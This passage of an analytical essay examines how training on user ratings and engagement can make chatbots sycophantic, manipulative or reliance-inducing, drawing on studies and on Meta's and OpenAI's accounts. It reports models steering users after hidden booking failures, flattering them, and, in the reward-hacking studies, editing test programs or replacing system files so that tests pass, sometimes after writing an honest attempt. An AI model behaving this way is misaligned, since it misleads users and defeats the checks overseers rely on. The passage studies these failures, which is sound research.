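In the booking setting, filtering led to subtler steering. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of them. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles might be tiring. When the ticket system failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. The judge often let this kind of reply through.

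In therapy talk, the judge did identify and remove the worst conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

A filter like this would probably do even less about reliance. Writing a user's message to a date looks harmless in any single conversation, so a judge that reads conversations one at a time has no basis for vetoing it. Detecting the reliance would require comparing the user's conversations to find, for example, that they had asked for the same help fifty times without learning to do it themselves.

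### How much depends on the simulated users

A sceptic could argue that the result follows from how the researchers designed their simulated users and scenarios. In the therapy conversations, gameable users give high ratings only when the model endorses the harmful act. In the booking task, the tool always fails, and when users ask for advice on actions, the risky choices consistently turn out well in the short run. Williams and colleagues concede that this is somewhat unrealistic, and that only experiments in real use could show how often such behaviour would arise.

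They reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to give feedback of this kind. Some people like hearing that they are right, and many rate a reply before its consequences appear. A failed booking that the user can't see would mislead almost anyone. The outcome also wasn't guaranteed, because the new training had to overcome the model's earlier safety training.

This reply is convincing for the booking setting, where the weakness affects everyone, but less convincing for the vulnerable minority. The experiment with 2% gameable users supplied notes that practically labelled them, and the experiments with subtle cues made half the users gameable. By the ratings above, switching from good to harmful treatment raises the rating by about 4.3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by about 5.4 with anyone else. Switching therefore raises the expected rating only when the chance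 that a user is gameable exceeds about 55%. A weak hint is enough if half of all users are gameable, but if only 2% are, the hint has to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others.

A note saying that someone believes everything the chatbot tells them could meet that standard, but a slightly needy first message couldn't. An assistant that remembers months of conversations might have strong enough evidence. Milder steering would also need less evidence, because it does less harm when the model misjudges someone.

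Williams and colleagues did not include real users in their experiments, partly because repeatedly deploying such a model would be costly and ethically doubtful. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes settings.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Simulated audiences can also reward false statements even when no one designed them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

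For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning version. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false statements.

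The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | False statements before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger than this. It sets a 6.3% rise in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the model trained to imitate winners and the second from the one trained on text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media does come from the same model as the 7.5-point gain reported beside it. False posts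 rose from 17 to about 49, which is hard to attribute to chance, but Llama's false posts became rarer on the same task.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. As before, the trained models won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased on average. But false election claims did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harms that appear therefore depend partly on how researchers describe the audience.

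El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This nearly matches the result with simulated customers, so simulated approval can predict human approval reasonably well, at least for product descriptions. The human result doesn't show that false claims won people over, because most of the pitches contained none. El and Zou also note that real users can use outside knowledge and might punish a fabricated claim.

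### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Neither experiment shows what ordinary preference data does to a model. Sycophancy has received the most study, and researchers disagree about its origin.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should make it worse. They assume that training finds the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the original model. Each reply's probability is then its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled, where *r* is the reward and β is how hard training pushes. If the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p*, then for small β that probability changes by about

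$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them.

Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training raises agreement to 41%. If corrections score half a point more instead, agreement falls to 21%. A model that starts at 2% agreement rises only to about 3%, because there are few agreeing replies to reinforce. But if each round of training starts from the result of the last, agreement rises from 2% to 53% in eight rounds. That may help explain how a model with safety training could go wrong so quickly in therapy conversations.

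An auditor should look at the highest-scoring replies as well as the average rewards, because training can increase agreement even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose that corrections always score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 4. Agreeing replies average 0.2, so training with a small β reduces agreement. At β = 1, the few replies that score 4 outweigh the rest, and agreement increases. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

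Measurements on openly published models suggest that preference training matters less in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on saved versions of three models, from before fine-tuning to final release. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

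These results don't contradict the theory, which allows preference training to have little effect on sycophancy or even to reduce it. Using a measure based on the models' internal activity, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones in all three model families. Training on this data still didn't reliably make the models more sycophantic.

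The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Many of their fine-tuning examples came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so imitation could pass on sycophancy that preference training had created in the larger models. An auditor who checks only the developer's own reward model would miss this source of sycophancy.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Before any fine-tuning, every model was already swayed by a claim in the question, and more by a professor's claim than by an unreliable source's. But before fine-tuning or preference training, the models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected. When the objection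 named another option, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence.

A developer can use the same approach to find out which training stage produces a behaviour, by saving a version of the model after each stage and testing every version. But these studies can't show what a company's own users would reward, because neither examined ratings from a live product.

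### Approval now and reliance later

Neither Williams and colleagues nor El and Zou rewarded or measured reliance. The audience in El and Zou's experiment makes a single choice, and the conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment last one or two turns. No user in either experiment loses a skill or returns the next week. Some of Williams and colleagues' gameable users depend too much on the chatbot, but the researchers gave them that trait before training began.

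Williams and colleagues tried counting approval over as many as ten turns, which might have revealed slower forms of manipulation. Training became unstable, and harm wasn't significantly greater than with one or two turns, which they attribute to their training method.

Their results are therefore most relevant to behaviour that users like immediately. If people rate a ready-made message more highly than a lesson in writing one, training on ratings could plausibly favour ready-made messages within a few rounds. Whether a model would also learn to avoid teaching people because they then come back for help is a separate question.

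To test whether a model learns to exploit users' reliance, researchers could reward it for the total number of visits from simulated users whose skills depend on its replies. In the first run, users' skills would affect how often they visit. The second run would use the same reward and still let skills change, but they would have no effect on visits. If the model taught less in the first run than in the second, it would have learned to exploit reliance rather than simply to give the answers users like.

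## What happened when companies used user signals on chatbots

Tests with simulated users can show that a model might learn to exploit approval, but mostly only companies with real customers can find out whether this happens in practice. Two companies have published accounts. Researchers at Meta described in detail how they made its AI characters more engaging, and OpenAI explained in two short posts why it withdrew a ChatGPT update. Journalists have reported more about OpenAI, partly from anonymous employees.

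The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) reports that smaller companies that make companion apps have openly optimised for engagement. It cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that users of two such apps, Chai and Character.ai, spend almost five times as many minutes a day there as ChatGPT users spend with ChatGPT. Training may have contributed to this gap, but people also open a companion app expecting a long conversation, whereas they often want one quick answer from ChatGPT. Google has promoted the fact that spoken conversations with its assistant Gemini last five times as long as typed ones. A spokesperson told the newspaper that Google makes its chatbot more engaging by making it more useful, but conversation length can't show whether that is true.

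### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. Paid raters' choices supplied the main reward, and predicted user reactions only helped to select examples for the model to imitate. The team tested each public version against its predecessor for a week, measuring breadth (how regularly people engaged) and depth (how much active users engaged).

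In the table, the win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt, so 50% means no improvement.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
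| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

If every change in depth lasted and built on the one before, the eight versions together would have increased active users' engagement by about 74%. The real figure could be lower, since part of the effect measured in a one-week test may be novelty. Nie and colleagues don't attribute all the growth in engagement to the models. They also write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but by their figures only six did.

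Version 12 was the clear failure. The reward model strongly preferred version 12's replies over the previous version's on real users' prompts, but preferred the previous version's on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies the reward model overrated. They decided to keep later win rates below 65%, ideally at about 60%.

They report that versions 13 to 15 respected this ceiling, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and still had one of the best results. Version 11 also did well at 66.5%. Version 12 differs more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14. However, a single failure is little evidence for a rule.

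Either rule would keep a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but neither would protect users from engaging too much. The team counted Version 12 as a failure because people engaged with it less. If it had left people unable to get through an evening without it, depth would probably have risen, and the team would have counted it as a success.

Engagement also rose for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one test, training the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older prompts raised depth by 10.6%. Version 10 started sending unrequested images, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main source of its gains.

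### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues kept predicted user reactions out of the reward partly because version 12 had failed. They had also found several biases in the models that predicted those reactions.

Users often give no thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, only when it then gives a concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to score those highly too. Han and colleagues found a similar link between hearts and the word "bye".

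The share of positive ratings also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can therefore predict ratings from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. A chatbot rewarded on those predictions might score higher by steering people towards the kind of conversation that gets the most thumbs-up. The prediction models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

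The bias against clarifying questions probably matters most for reliance. When an assistant asks someone what they want to tell their date, that person still does part of the work. But people tend to rate concrete answers, such as a ready-made message that does the work for them.

Meta was still training for engagement, even though it left the predictions out of the reward. The raters had ranked replies by how engaging they were, so it is unsurprising that, in a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation both correlated highly with the reward model built from the raters' choices. Leaving the predictions out may have helped Meta avoid some crude errors, such as favoring goodbyes.

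Removing a feature from the reward may not stop the model from learning it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in its prompts. If the assistant in those turns already does everything for the user, the model might copy that too.

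### No measure of dependence

Nie and colleagues list well-being as one purpose of conversations with the characters, but none of their published metrics tracks it. They measured unnecessary refusals, reply length, emojis, positive sentiment, failures to follow instructions, repetitive phrases and performance on standard tests such as maths and coding. Their safety checks covered harmful content. Nothing in the paper would show whether users felt unable to stop, saw less of their friends or lost a skill.

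Some of the metrics might penalize replies that discouraged reliance. The team treated a fall in "preachy" replies as an improvement, and often it probably was. But an automatic grader might also label a character's reply as preachy for suggesting that someone call a friend instead of chatting until two in the morning.

The averages also don't show which users engaged more. An 18.2% rise in depth could mean that every active user engaged 18.2% more, or that a tenth of them, starting from average use, nearly tripled their use while the rest didn't change. These cases would worry an auditor to very different degrees, and Meta could tell them apart using records it already has.

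### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

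OpenAI gave a fuller explanation later that week. The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and the additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can combine in this way. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward, and two points higher on each of two new rewards. With only one new reward added, at 20% of the total weight, the flattering reply still scores lower overall, by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so a developer who tested each new reward separately would approve both. With both added at 20% each, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6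 × 1 = 0.2 points.

OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. To measure the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same update with and without them, and neither post reports such a comparison.

The update also passed most of its pre-release checks. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they did not report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it did not include the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

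The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because both depended on users' approval. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably like a flattering model in a test too. Apart from the testers' doubts, all the evidence OpenAI describes came from user approval or from tests that didn't measure flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes address the failure directly. Its first post also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help or harm users depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, which neither post explains. If OpenAI used return visits, it could reward the assistant for leaving people unable to manage alone.

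In comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe welcomed the company's openness but called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Excluding the data would also discard useful information, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with the answer.

### The version that brought people back

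OpenAI mentions in its posts that its A/B tests track "usage patterns", but doesn't say which patterns favoured the update. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more specific account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the replies of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team found HH too flattering and too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's posts discuss the flattery but not the eagerness, which is more closely connected to reliance.

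Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff at the time. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to. By that standard, HH would have been the most useful candidate in the test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

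Users outside the test noticed the flattery almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. People can share an exchange like that as a joke, but they are unlikely to complain about an assistant that does a little more of their work each week. OpenAI caught the flattery quickly, but that offers little assurance that it would catch growing reliance.

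Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the version the company had just restored. In August, OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much of the harm came from training on user approval, or how common such crises are.

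### Warnings outside the release process

OpenAI had some evidence about heavy use before the April update. In March, it and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the results of a month-long trial of 981 people. On average, the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

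Safety researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the study gave them the idea of reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team to add the reminders. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm.

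Doubts about the study may have been reasonable, but the company could have added better measurements to its next A/B test. Instead, return visits strongly influenced which version it chose, and the study had little influence. The company could act on a small rise in visits without knowing the cause, yet it expected stronger evidence before trying to reduce a possible harm.

OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. An ordinary A/B test could easily miss a change in a rate this low. With 100,000 users in each arm, about 150 in the control group would show these signs. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, about 180 in the test group would, a difference that could well be due to chance. A company with hundreds of millions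 of users can run a larger test, but it has to choose to measure this outcome.

### Pressure to use more signals

GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages, Turley declared a "Code Orange." He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

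Weeks later, Altman sent his staff a "code red" memo, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in December. AP's summary of the report lists speed, reliability and personalisation among the improvements he asked for, and notes that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to questions. According to a passage reproduced on Low's blog (2025), Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal took this as a call to rely on those signals more heavily, but it could also mean using them more carefully. The memo alone doesn't show what OpenAI then did.

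The Journal also reported on OpenAI's earlier use of such signals in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. According to notes on the article, unnamed people involved in training said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". So the April update wasn't the only time that user approval influenced the model, and removing the thumbs-up reward would have left this source in place.

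According to the same account, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Training on preferences seems to have made the model more appealing without making it much more capable. That can be fine, because people may reasonably prefer a clearer explanation of the same facts. But when users like a new version much better and it solves no more problems, an auditor should find out what they like about it.

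OpenAI has also used human feedback to discourage user reliance. 404 Media reported that the company hires hundreds of contractors to read and rate real conversations, and The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* summarises the findings. Internal documents seen by 404 Media instruct the contractors to discourage excessive agreeableness and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. The documents don't identify the model that OpenAI is training this way.

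### Advice about relationships

In November 2026, the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given it. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had found that ChatGPT could heighten users' emotions and make matters worse. It also gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a partner would love the user again, and began analysing situations before it had enough context.

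That last fault resembles the bias against clarifying questions that Nie and colleagues found in thumbs-up data. Training on ratings could produce it, because people rarely give good ratings to a question that comes before the advice. But no account of the document links the fault to ratings, and a model could also learn to answer too early from the examples it imitates.

The document supports only limited conclusions about reliance. OpenAI hasn't published it, and Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos* notes that the figures don't show how many people ask for advice, how often they return or whether they act on what they read. A million people who each ask once would produce the same share of conversations as 20,000 people who each ask 50 times, but the second pattern would be a much better reason to investigate reliance.

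Anthropic has found similar faults in its own assistant. Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of the conversations it examined, and Claude agreed too readily with the user in a quarter of those about relationships. Anthropic says it has changed its training to reduce this behaviour. The 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 15%, because the companies may define advice differently, and Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* reports that Anthropic calculated its share after filtering the sample.

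An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company had worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions answer difficult questions about relationships. Ámbito describes a benchmark, MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after consulting more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists in 22 countries. It checks whether the assistant asks for enough information, respects the user's ability to decide and recognises when someone needs professional help. These checks should detect some of the faults described in the internal document, including premature advice.

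They are less suited to someone like Kyle, a finance worker in New York whom the Times interviewed. He had ChatGPT write his messages to women. He also secretly recorded dates, which he now regrets, so that he could ask Claude what he might have done better. He may have learned something from Claude's feedback, but having ChatGPT write his messages may also have let him avoid learning it. To find out which effect was stronger, a company would have to ask him to write a few messages himself.

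## Why a model may not learn what its objective rewards

An incentive makes a behaviour more likely, but training may not produce that behaviour, and a model can behave the same way for reasons unrelated to the objective. For example, a company that chooses between versions of its assistant by counting return visits might still end up with one that teaches people to write their own messages. Another company might reward only accuracy and get an assistant that writes every message for its users.

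| | Writes the message for the user | Teaches the user to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive present: the company counts return visits, which fall when users learn | Versions that taught less won more tests, and the habit grew | All the versions taught equally, so selection had nothing to work on |
| Incentive absent: the company rewards only accuracy | The model imitates the many finished messages in its pre-training text | Fine-tuning examples showed explanations, and the reward didn't work against them |

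An auditor who sees an assistant writing messages for users can't tell from that alone whether the training objective caused the habit. Even if the objective rewards return visits, the habit may have another source. If it came from pre-training text, removing that reward won't make the assistant teach users to write their own messages.

### Behaviour that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. If a model does something once in a million replies and training samples 100,000 replies, there is about a 90% chance that the behaviour never appears. If the model does it once in 10,000 replies, it will appear about ten times, which may be enough for training to reinforce it.

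In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show that what a model learns can depend heavily on this starting point. They gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle, which was to combine some numbers into a target, and rewarded any answer that a test program accepted. The models could also edit the puzzle and the test program, so they could earn the reward without solving the puzzle. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

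The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that the test program accepted, and 1.2% were cheats. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at first. But after the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with the same reward, two of them cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never did.

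The incentive was present from the start, so the clean models from the first round were very weak evidence about the reward. The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on a dataset with nearly 190 cheats among 15,600 solutions, but reached about 80% after one with 100 cheats among 2,000. A developer who fine-tunes a new assistant on an old one's conversations could include such examples by accident, since users will have asked the old one for many ready-made messages.

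A model may also need to know about an exploit before training can reward using it. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four openly available models on programming tasks with three loopholes (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the models had only read about the loopholes in earlier training documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them, but the two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI didn't. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to use them, even though the prompt also told them not to.

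GPT-OSS models do not always need such help. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained the larger one, GPT-OSS 120B, on a more varied set of programming tasks, arranged to encourage exploration. The model found loopholes that nobody had described to it, and once replaced a basic system program so that every test appeared to pass. The other model in their experiment, Kimi K2.5, learned to cheat in some environments but never found the loopholes in another.

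### Rewards that are too late, too small or outweighed

A model may produce a behaviour often during training and still not learn that the objective rewards it. If the model learns only from each reply's own rating, it gets no credit for a visit next week. If the objective credits later visits, the effect of one reply can be hard to detect among the effects of all the others. Suppose that including a lesson in a reply lowers the user's chance of returning only from 60% to 59.8%, because the user reads dozens of other replies in the meantime. Detecting this difference statistically with 80% probability would take about 940,000 replies with a lesson and as many without. Training doesn't involve significance tests, but the same noise affects the model's updates. A company with hundreds of millions of users has enough data to find such an effect, but a short training run probably doesn't.

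Other rewards may also outweigh the incentive. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender that could gain by driving away unpredictable users. It might gain more by changing the interests of the users it has, or by improving its predictions. Khalifa's team similarly found that some models began cheating when their honest performance stopped improving, although others gave up correct solutions to cheat. An assistant may likewise gain so much at first from getting facts right that training barely affects its users' reliance. The incentive would then matter more in later versions, once the easy improvements had run out.

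Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's replies become less like those of the model it started from. This penalty can keep an initially rare behaviour rare even when the behaviour earns extra reward. Under the assumptions that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward it earns and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

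Golechha and colleagues gave 4 points for passing the tests and tried penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{200}$, so even a model that cheated once in a thousand attempts would learn to cheat practically every time. Keeping that model's cheating rate below 1% would require a weight of about 1.7, which would hold back an honest skill worth 4 points just as much. The formula is only a rough guide, because the training method rescales rewards, but it fits the results. All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty weights.

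The larger penalty also made Olmo 32B more likely to write out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheat anyway. An auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed some of the cheating.

Some models are too weak to exploit an incentive. On the simulated news site, for example, only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy did so. To exploit an incentive that rewards reliance, a model must at least be able to tell when withholding a lesson will bring people back and when it will annoy them.

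### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

A model can learn a behaviour before any user rates its answers. In the multiple-choice tests of sycophancy, models agreed with a professor's false claim after pre-training alone. Later training can also produce behaviour that appeared in none of the training examples.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on maths conversations in which the user proposed an answer and was always right. The model learned to praise the user, agree, and then work through the problem. No example rewarded agreement with a wrong answer, because the user never gave one, but the trained model agreed with wrong answers too. An assistant rewarded for writing finished emails for busy office workers might similarly write finished messages for someone who wanted to learn to write their own.

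The connection can be much less obvious than this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions, while a version trained on popular tastes did not. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly in many other situations. An auditor reading the training examples would have found no incentive to be malicious.

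Something similar could happen when a developer trains an assistant to sound warm. The comforting replies it learns from may also readily agree with the user, or seldom suggest talking to a friend. The model could then learn these habits too, even though the developer wanted only the warm tone.

Errors in a reward model make it harder to say which row of the table applies. With the Meta chatbot that said "bye" too often, an auditor who looked only at why users gave hearts would find no incentive to do this, while one who tested the model that predicted hearts would find a strong one. Version 12 of Meta's characters failed similarly, by learning replies that its reward model overrated.

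### Habits, goals and reward

A model can also learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training, and keep pursuing it when the two no longer coincide. This is goal misgeneralisation, where the model's abilities carry over to a new situation but the aim its developer intended does not.

Wichers's team created a simple version of this problem by training a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambience scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored lower. The model could do well by judging the whole review or by looking for comments on the ambience. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test data, the model's accuracy fell well below that of a model trained without the pattern.

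An AI language tutor could go wrong like this if its developer trained it only with diligent pupils, who finish their lessons and learn from them. The tutor would earn the same reward whether it aimed to get pupils to finish or to help them learn. If it had learned to get them to finish, it might give less diligent pupils lessons so easy that they learned nothing, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the training record.

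The usual training methods don't require a model to want reward, although people often describe reward that way. If a model writes a warm, complete reply and gets a high rating, the update may strengthen the habit of writing such replies, even if the model doesn't represent ratings at all. Training does select for high ratings, but this doesn't show that the model wants them, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies them.

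This argument faces a serious objection when the model has been pre-trained on human writing. Such a model has been trained on text about ratings and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it could start out able to reason about what would score well, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal that leads directly to high scores, without a further plan behind it.

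The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* treats motivations as whatever survives selection. It asks which patterns inside a model would lead to actions that keep those same patterns in the released version, and describes three candidates:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward.
- A schemer wants selection as a means to some long-term goal of its own.
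- A kludge is a bundle of separate aims and habits that happened to score well, such as telling users what they want to hear.

At their best, all three would behave identically in training, but they could behave very differently after release. Suppose a company lets its assistant message users first. A kludge that gives complete, friendly answers would probably keep doing that. A model that wanted high ratings might work out when each user tends to be in a generous mood and message them then. The post's author warns that the framework leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motivations, and that these may also change during use.

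Yudelson and Ivanov found some evidence for both habits and reward-seeking. After training, their models pursued reward more than before in several new tests, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But the increase was largest where the task resembled training or the scoring rule was fairly obvious. In a maze test, the model could have found the file with the scoring rule by looking around. It seldom looked, though it exploited the rule when it did find the file. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They also say they may not have trained the models for long enough.

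The user with the dating messages may become as dependent on a kludge that always writes the message as on a model whose goal is to bring him back. The distinction matters when an auditor has to predict what the assistant will do with a new feature or a new kind of user.

### Changing the instructions but not the reward

Developers can influence what a model learns from a reward by changing the instructions in the training prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before using the model.

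Tan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less need for training to change the model's general behaviour.

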